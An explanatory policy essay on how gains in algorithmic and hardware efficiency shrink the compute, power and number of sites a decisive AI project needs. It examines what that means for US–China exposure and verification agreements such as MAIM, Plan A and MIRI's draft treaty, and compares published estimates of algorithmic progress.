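# How more efficient algorithms shrink the chips, power and sites that a strategically decisive AI project needs

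## Why agreements to keep AI projects exposed depend on large sites

Companies build the strongest AI models in a few very large data centers, the biggest of which can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego. Several proposals for restraining an AI race between the United States and China rely on that fact. Under such an exposure agreement, each side would keep its AI projects where the other can see them and, if necessary, disable them. Both would also limit hiding, dispersal and hardening (protecting a site against attack). No such agreement is in force.

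The amount of computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms, data and training methods. If it falls far enough, work that now takes a city's worth of power might fit into an ordinary industrial building, or into several far apart. How long an agreement to keep AI projects exposed could hold depends on how fast computing needs fall and who can use the better methods.

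### Why a rival might accept exposure

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use such a system peacefully. Each state therefore has reason to build one quickly and to stop its rivals from building one first.

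Exposure gives each side less reason to hurry. If each side can see how far the other has got, and could wreck the other's project before it finishes, racing in secret is no longer a promising way to win. Neither side then has to race merely because it suspects the other is racing.

This only works if there is time to act. The response window runs from the discovery of a violation until it is too late to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work, has argued that the window could be too short to be useful, because once AIs do the AI research, the last stretch might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even on their view, the window opens only when the violation is discovered, so a project that stays hidden until it succeeds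 leaves no time to respond.

### The deterrence proposal and Plan A

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence against projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff. Under MAIM, a state threatens to derail a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes.

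Part of MAIM is a forecast. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates it as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival and will therefore forcibly stop rivals, with or without an agreement. MAIM comes close to an exposure agreement because it includes measures to keep such a standoff stable: agreed steps of escalation, inspections, and restraint in fortifying one's own sites. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this restraint to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left themselves open to attack by limiting their defenses against each other's missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the framework keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other".

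Without the restraint, projects could become so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. *Against racing to AGI* calls that situation dangerously unstable.

Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argue that a state loses its program whether it halts the work or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on hardening, which would reveal its intentions, so the threat has some value even where it fails to stop the project. Their answer assumes that the rival notices the hardening, which is much easier with a huge site than with a modest one.

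The other version is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, and the group says it isn't a best guess about what will happen. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

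The deal assumes that the two governments don't trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing chips, and move almost all of them into licensed data centers that the other side can audit. Chips inside this system are declared compute, which their owner reports and opens to inspection. Covert compute is whatever a party keeps back, and the plan allows for a small amount.

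Plan A enforces the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, explains that either side can destroy the other's computing capacity if it is willing to lose its own. Plan A therefore relies on retaliation, which MAIM does not. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why the plan needs such a drastic threat. If the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. Chip production continues under the deal, so both sides would enter that race with far more chips than they have now.

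The same critical essay objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it covers in great detail how to make compute visible and lock both countries into the stalemate but has almost nothing on how they would decide what to permit. That complaint seems fair, and it applies to exposure in general, because being able to see and reach a rival's project doesn't settle what the rival may do with it. But rivals must first be able to see and reach each other's projects, and in both proposals this is easy mainly because the projects are enormous.

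### How large the leading sites are

Compute means the computation used to train or run AI, and also the chips that supply it. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast amount of data. Inference runs the finished model. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few chips can run a copy of it (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

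Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, ranks Colossus 2, in Memphis, first in both power and compute. The table gives its latest estimates for the five sites with the most power and, for comparison, a Chinese site from its *AI data centers updates*. The power column counts only the capacity for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

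| Site | Owner | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

These figures go out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts. In September 2026, Colossus 2 was estimated at 946 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. The estimate was the same in early November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle first. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every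 seven months since August 2024.

A site like this is hard to miss. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page traces the site's construction largely from satellite and drone pictures and company statements. In September 2025 Epoch counted 121 chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts, and saw natural gas turbines being installed just across the Mississippi border. By June 2026 it had worked out from the cooling and the turbines that the site supported some 850 to 900 megawatts. If a research group can follow a project this closely with commercial images, an intelligence service can surely do at least as well. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the bulk and heat of such a site also make it difficult to put underground, out of reach of conventional weapons.

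Data centers become harder to find while they are still large by everyday standards. Epoch AI says this happens below about 100 megawatts, and that these smaller sites can together add up to a lot of power. Today's largest sites also reflect what companies consider worth building, which may be far more than a strategically decisive model requires. A large site can run many jobs at once, including inference for paying customers. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, for example.

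### The two lines that a compute agreement can draw

An agreement about compute can limit the number of operations used in a training run, and it can limit the size of a cluster (a group of linked chips) that may go unregistered. The training limit is closer to what the parties worry about, since bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models. But inspectors can't see from outside how many operations a run uses. A limit on clusters is easier to check because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

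The strictest worked example is MIRI's draft treaty, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its purpose is to stop progress toward superintelligence altogether, possibly for decades, but it relies partly on exposure. It would gather chips into declared facilities, making them "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

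The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance reporting and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and smaller runs need no permission. The ban starts at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

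The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents, hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Colossus 2 is roughly 90,000 times the limit.

By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take around a week to do a training run of 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger, so it would take the same chips about two years. Someone who stays under the cluster limit can therefore break the training limit only very slowly, or by linking many small clusters, which the draft also prohibits.

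*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes verification in the same order. Inspectors first locate the chips, then exclude the facilities that couldn't support a large training run, and then verify that the remaining ones aren't carrying one out. Excluding facilities that are too small saves effort because inspectors can concentrate on relatively few places. Scher and Thiergart were already uneasy about this step. Developers who face no ban will do their large runs in a few big data centers, but a state cheating on a ban would probably spread the work out, and inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small sites.

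### How efficiency wears the lines down

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a given capability takes. A project's physical footprint is the chips, electric power, buildings and number of sites that it needs. The argument that exposure agreements erode over time connects the two:

1. Better algorithms, data and training methods raise algorithmic efficiency.
2. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore falls.
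3. A project aiming at that capability needs fewer chips and less power, so its sites can shrink.
4. Smaller sites are easier to hide or to disperse, and a rival finds it harder to discover the project in time and to disable all of it.

More efficient algorithms weaken both the treaty's training limit and its monitoring threshold. Barnett warns that a dangerous model may become trainable with less compute than the training limit allows, and that it may become trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, and conclude that the cluster size inspectors must watch falls at the same rate. If the limit of 16 H100-equivalents had no slack at the start, it would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. This is a large part of why the draft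 treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues call normally a bad idea.

Astral Codex Ten, which supports Plan A, gives the same worry as one reason not to let the deal run too long. It argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between parties who don't trust each other becomes impossible.

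None of the steps is guaranteed. A small secret team may be unable to obtain or use the improvements that a large laboratory has. A project may need many chips to run a finished model, even if it needed few to train it. And a small building can still contain chips that inspectors have traced from the factory.

The phrase "a given capability" is also ambiguous, which affects how much the argument proves. Suppose that a model is decisive if it gives its owner an advantage that rivals cannot answer. The threshold for this could be fixed or relative. On a fixed threshold, a model becomes decisive by reaching a set capability, regardless of what anyone else has. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems uses a fixed threshold, and so does the chief red line in MAIM, the point at which AIs carry out AI research entirely by themselves. On a relative threshold, a model is decisive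 if it outperforms rivals' models by enough. The fear of being left at a large disadvantage, which also drives MAIM, concerns a relative threshold.

Suppose a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today and that requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, it requires about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. If the capability is decisive in itself, a hidden project then needs about an eightieth of the original compute. But if the hidden project has to beat a declared rival, its footprint may not have shrunk at all, because the rival may have the same improved algorithms and several times as many chips as before.

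## How a training requirement becomes chips, megawatts and sites

Two short formulas convert the FLOP of a training run into chips and power:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilization × training time)

power = chips × watts per chip

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform. Utilization is the share of that peak a real run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Training time is in seconds. Watts per chip covers the chip and its share of the server, network and cooling.

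A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times what DeepSeek-V3 took, would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Each H100, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilization, performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts. Nobody knows how much compute a decisive model would need, so 10^26 is only an illustration, but a run ten times as large would need ten times the chips and power over the same 100 days.

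Now suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year for three years, a 27-fold improvement. The same capability then takes 3.7×10^24 FLOP, and the 100-day run needs about 1,070 chips and 1.5 megawatts.

Even the larger version is small by current standards. It would take up about 2 percent of Colossus 2 and draw 40 megawatts, below the roughly 100 megawatts under which Epoch AI finds data centers harder to spot. It could also be split up, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Six such sites would be enough here, each drawing about 7 megawatts. After the 27-fold gain, the run would need only 1,070 chips. These would easily fit at one of the six sites, but they are still 67 times the cluster limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

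### How far to trust the inputs

The peak speed is the most reliable number. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to convert FLOP into dollars, with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. For a model trained with less precise 8-bit numbers, it uses 1.513×10^15, which would cut the chips needed in the example to about 19,000.

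Utilization matters more and is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training, so 40 percent looks optimistic. But their range is for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, which has the same peak speed but slower links between chips. At 35 percent, the example needs 33,000 chips and 46 megawatts. At 15 percent, it needs 77,000 chips and 108 megawatts, which is no longer such a small site. A covert project would probably achieve lower utilization than a leading company, particularly if it had to link chips in different places. Utilization has improved slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year across 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates.

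The draft treaty's arithmetic also depends on chip utilization. Its estimate that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP holds only if they run at almost their full 16-bit speed, or about half their 8-bit speed. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, the run takes 18 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about five years rather than two. Overestimating utilization makes sense for a treaty, since a violator may use its chips efficiently.

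Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Overheads of 20 to 50 percent would raise that to between 1.5 and 1.9 kilowatts if the servers ran at full power, which they usually don't. The figure for the leading system of March 2025 is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. So 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a little low, and the 40 megawatts could be nearer 45 or 50.

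### What better chips add

Chips improve too, and it's easy to credit algorithms with gains that came from hardware. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, peaks at about 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It also draws more power than the H100, about 1.8 kilowatts per chip at the server, or almost 2 kilowatts with the cooling allowance used in the H100 example. The table compares the 100-day run on both chips at 40 percent utilization.

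| Chip | Training FLOP | Chips | Power (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 |
| B200 | 10^26 | 12,900 | 25 |
| H100 | 3.7×10^24 | 1,070 | 1.5 |
| B200 | 3.7×10^24 | 480 | 0.9 |

The newer chip cuts the number of chips needed by more than half, but it cuts power by a factor of only 1.6. Nvidia announced the two chips two years apart, so energy efficiency improved by roughly a quarter a year. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but the large sites are consistent with it. Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kilowatts of electrical capacity for computing per H100-equivalent, before cooling, compared with almost 1.3 for a server full of actual H100s. At this pace, three years of better hardware would halve the power a run needs, while three years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year would divide it by 27.

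Chinese hardware needs much more power for the same amount of computation. Huawei's Horinger site has 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. The 10^26 FLOP run would take about 61 megawatts there and 24 at Colossus 2, before cooling and assuming equal utilization. A covert Chinese project restricted to domestic chips would therefore use two or three times as much electricity and give off two or three times as much heat as an American one with the same computing power, making it easier to detect by either sign.

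If an agreement sets its limit in H100-equivalents, the limit automatically adjusts for faster chips, because one B200 counts as more than two H100s, but it doesn't adjust for better algorithms. Faster chips and better algorithms both make a project harder to detect by its heat or power demand.

### Longer runs on fewer chips

Doubling the training time halves the number of chips and the power needed. The training run in the example takes about 2.9 million chip-days and 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity however long it lasts, so a project with enough time could use very little hardware.

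Patience has a cost, though, because a project that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms, and perhaps more money. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turn this into a bound. Suppose a developer wants the most effective compute it can get by some deadline. If it starts t years before the deadline, it gets t years of computing, but with the hardware, algorithms and budget of the starting date. Waiting improves those at a combined rate g and shortens the run. The total is proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is largest when t = 1/g. The longest useful run is then

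T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of hardware efficiency (computation per dollar), g_S that of algorithmic (software) efficiency, and g_I that of spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tripling every year gives a rate of 1.10.

Sevilla and colleagues got a bound of 6.5 months using the growth rates available in 2022, but growth has since been faster. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold, the continuous growth rates add up to 2.67 a year and the bound is about 4.5 months. The hardware and algorithm figures are close to the 1.35 and 3 in Epoch AI's later update, which gives a range of 2 to 6 for algorithms. The spending figure lies between the growth rates that Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates for compute spending at OpenAI (3-fold a year) and Anthropic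 (4-fold). This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is only a rough stand-in for training budgets.

In its update, Epoch AI leaves spending out of the sum, reasoning that a developer with more money can add chips during the run. That gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Epoch added a case to the original analysis in which new chips join the run but the training recipe doesn't change. With the three growth factors above, this case gives about 6.3 months.

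Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that past runs were short enough to satisfy every version of the bound except the strictest, but that the data didn't support the theory's account of how researchers choose a run's length. It seems best to read the bound as a statement about incentives, since a developer can train for longer but should expect a competitor who starts later to overtake it.

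A covert project with a fixed stock of chips and no safe way to buy more gains nothing by waiting for better hardware or bigger budgets. Its only reason to delay a training run is that algorithms are improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the longest useful run becomes about 11 months. The 10^26 FLOP run would then need 8,700 H100s and 12 megawatts.

An agreement that slows AI progress similarly makes longer runs worthwhile for everyone, because waiting brings less improvement. A project can then train the same model on fewer chips. The table applies the simple bound to the 10^26 FLOP example, using H100s throughout.

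| What still improves each year | Longest useful run | H100s needed | Power (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware 1.37×, algorithms 3×, spending 3.5× | 4.5 months | 21,000 | 30 |
| Hardware 1.37×, algorithms 3× | 8.5 months | 11,000 | 16 |
| Hardware 1.37×, algorithms 1.5× | 17 months | 5,700 | 8 |
| Hardware 1.37× only | 38 months | 2,500 | 3.5 |

So restraint can shrink the site that inspectors have to find, by a factor of more than eight in the extreme case. This isn't a good argument against restricting algorithmic research, because longer runs shrink the site only once, whereas the gains from better algorithms keep accumulating. A 38-month run also gives inspectors that long to discover it. Very long runs are hard to keep going, too. Sevilla and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, its engineers couldn't go more than a day or two without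 a failure that needed manual repair.

A limit on cluster size has to account for how long a small cluster could keep training. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would perform about 6×10^23 FLOP in 38 months. That is below the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty bans training runs, but far above the 10^22 FLOP at which they need approval.

### The compute outside the final run

All these figures are for one successful training run. Before starting it, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Some runs fail. Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the final training run, which produces the finished model, exclude the "derisking" runs that prepare for it.

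The best evidence on how much this leaves out comes from OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu compared what each company spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released about three months later. They took the R&D spending of MiniMax and Z.ai from stock market filings and already had an estimate for OpenAI.

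| Company | R&D compute spending | Share going to final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs drops to about 12 percent. Still, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs.

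Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, with more idle time between jobs, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher than its share of the spending. But spending is arguably the better measure of a project's physical footprint, since an idle chip takes up as much room as a busy one.

If the final run in the 10^26 FLOP example accounts for between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of all the chip time, the whole project needs 13 to 30 million chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 35,000 to 83,000 H100s drawing 49 to 116 megawatts. If every part of the project became 27 times more efficient, it would need 1,300 to 3,100 chips and 2 to 4 megawatts. These figures probably overstate the needs of a project to build only one model, because a company's R&D budget also pays for research that benefits later models. A follower might also skip experiments whose results it can learn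 from others. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data and found that MiniMax fits the idea but Z.ai doesn't.

Experiments are also easier to spread across sites than a final run. Many are small and independent, so they don't need tens of thousands of connected chips. The total chip count matters to an inspector who tracks chips from the factory, while one who searches for large buildings may see only the site of the final run.

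Newer figures suggest that research still takes most of a leading developer's compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serve customers. Those figures don't separate final training runs from other R&D, and the split can change. Epoch AI notes that a developer can enlarge its training runs for a year or two by giving them more of the compute it already has. The share going to training runs can also fall. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks its total development compute was probably higher. Under an agreement that counted only final runs, this would have appeared as a decline.

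An estimate based only on the main training run (pre-training) leaves out post-training, the training that follows it, for example to improve a model's reasoning. Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run. Leaving it out mattered little when pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of the total. But in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

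Post-training also takes more chips than its FLOP count suggests. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. Producing the attempts uses chips inefficiently, and Denain and Wu assume at most 20 percent utilization. At 10 percent utilization, post-training with a tenth of the example's FLOP would add 40 percent to the example's chip-days.

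Training a model may also depend on compute spent running or training other models. Epoch AI, in a 2025 analysis with writers from Google DeepMind, notes that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute, an unusually high share. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's run leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and produce its answers. That compute belongs in the project's footprint if the project had to build the teacher itself, but if it could use someone else's, most of the chips involved would be in another party's data center.

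## How fast the training compute for a given capability is falling

MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That figure is common, but published estimates run from 3× to 60× a year, as Barnett points out, and some evidence suggests less than 3×. Differences in the yearly rate compound. After three years at 3×, matching the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 1,070 H100s, but after three years at 10× it would take 29.

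### Catching up and going first

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is what better methods contribute to capabilities that nobody had before. Researchers can observe catch-up progress fairly directly from release dates, test scores and training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because researchers would need to know how well older methods, such as those of 2020, would do with today's budgets, and nobody trains an enormous model with outdated methods to find out.

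Better methods have helped developers behind the frontier much more than those at it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the scale of training compute, which rose almost 5,000-fold for the top-scoring model. But among ten major developers, there was a 50-fold fall, from about 1.3×10^23 to 2.5×10^21 FLOP, in the compute needed to score a modest 15 percent (adjusted for guessing) on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. MIRI's draft treaty would require inspectors to approve a run of the earlier size but would let the later one proceed without permission.

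A follower knows that the goal is achievable, may find out how the leader did it, and can sometimes train on the answers of existing models. The leader's run may also have used more compute than it needed, which makes it easy to match with less.

Catch-up progress is the better guide to what a covert project needs if the project is following a declared rival toward a fixed threshold. But catch-up progress only starts once somebody has crossed that threshold. If an agreement stops every declared project short of the decisive capability, a covert project has nobody to follow on the last stretch. Catch-up rates would then underestimate the compute it needs for that stretch, though they would still apply up to the point where the declared projects stopped.

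### Two ways of measuring

In the simpler method, researchers choose a test score and find the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. They plot these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the slope of the line through the points gives the yearly fall.

The other method fits a statistical model of compute, date and performance to many AI models at once. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for 231 language models, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Their data run from 2012 to 2023, and their equation is roughly

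L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. q_N and q_D represent the quality of the software and grow exponentially with the calendar year, so the same N and D give a lower error in a later year. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

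The study, which covers only pretraining, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8× reduction a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×, and it is the main source of the familiar 3× figure. A later recalculation with updated data left the central estimate unchanged but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites a 2024 study for its figure of 2× to 6× a year.

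Error in predicting text isn't quite what people mean by capability, and most capability tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Tests overlap in the models they cover, so a model's place on the scale can be worked out even if it never took the same tests as its predecessors. They then assumed that

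C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its training recipe. The constant k measures how much capability extra compute buys when the recipe stays the same. If the recipes of leading models improve by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. But the result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family, with a k of 0.20, gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20×. Including statistical error, the range across families is 1× to 50× a year.

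Other methods give different estimates for the same collection of models. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20× a year. Tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least compute gives a median of 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×. Estimating k from all the models with known compute, rather than from the Llama families, lowers the estimate for leading models to 2.7× a year, though this probably understates progress because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training recipes. The central estimate therefore ranges from about 3× to 20× a year, depending on the method.

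### Estimates for recent years

The highest prominent estimate comes from Aaron Scher, first author of the draft treaty, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Scher estimated how fast the least training compute used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgment is close to 60×. For the following year, Scher expects a rate of about 20×, lower than the figure in the title, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

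Some of the lines are much more reliable than others. At a score of 45, six models released within about seven months of each other imply a fall of 30,000× a year, which can't be a real trend. The line for a score of 20 spans 28 months. It starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, which was probably the first model to reach that score, and the compute needed then fell at about 9× a year. The lines for lower scores also start with GPT-4, but only because the data lack earlier, weaker models, so their starting model is far better than those scores require. The best-supported line in Scher's data therefore suggests a rate nearer 10× than 60×.

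That is also the best guess of Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho puts the rate at about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, but writes that "the evidence looks pretty shoddy" and that the guess might change from one day to the next.

Mertens and colleagues get a lower figure for the progress that developers share. They estimate that reaching a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in their last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than in their first (October 2022 to September 2023). The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so compute fell by roughly 3.5× a year. For a mathematics test, they estimate an 11-fold drop, or about 4.4× a year.

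| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 tests | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI (Scher) | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60×, with 20× expected | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | Not stated as a yearly range |
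| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | Judgment based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Later work has mostly reused these numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6× estimate but uses 3× to be conservative. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer overall estimate than Ho's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. It took its rate from the existing literature, where published estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

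### Three comparisons between pairs of models

Comparing individual pairs of models is a useful check because it requires fewer statistical assumptions. Ho compares gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro with about 16,000 questions.

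Ho converts the difference in scores into a difference in compute by looking at how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, excluding those that reason at length before answering. From that trend, Ho estimates roughly how much compute a model of the older kind would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Dividing this by the compute that gpt-oss-20b actually took gives a total saving of between 40-fold and 4,000-fold over a little more than five years, or 2× to 5× a year.

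This estimate may be too high for two reasons. MMLU came out after GPT-3, so OpenAI can't have prepared GPT-3 for it, whereas later developers knew the test well. Also, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from extra inference compute. But the estimate may also be too low, because the earlier GPT models differed in their recipes as well as their compute. Some of the improvement along the trend line therefore came from software, and attributing it to compute makes the saving look smaller.

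A comparison over seven years gives a lower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a skeptical essay, compares OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for software. Its guess is that a factor of 2.5 within that came from running the chips better, which raises utilization but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed. The remaining 40-fold fall in training compute works out to only about 1.7× a year.

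Scher's example gives a far higher rate. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6×10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months later, it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train and outperformed the older model. That is an 11-fold fall, equivalent to about 46× a year. Both models come from the same developer, so the gap can't be due to one company being better than another. But the newer model reasons at length and produced about seven times as much text to complete the same tests, so using it takes up part of the compute saved in training. Scher also chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

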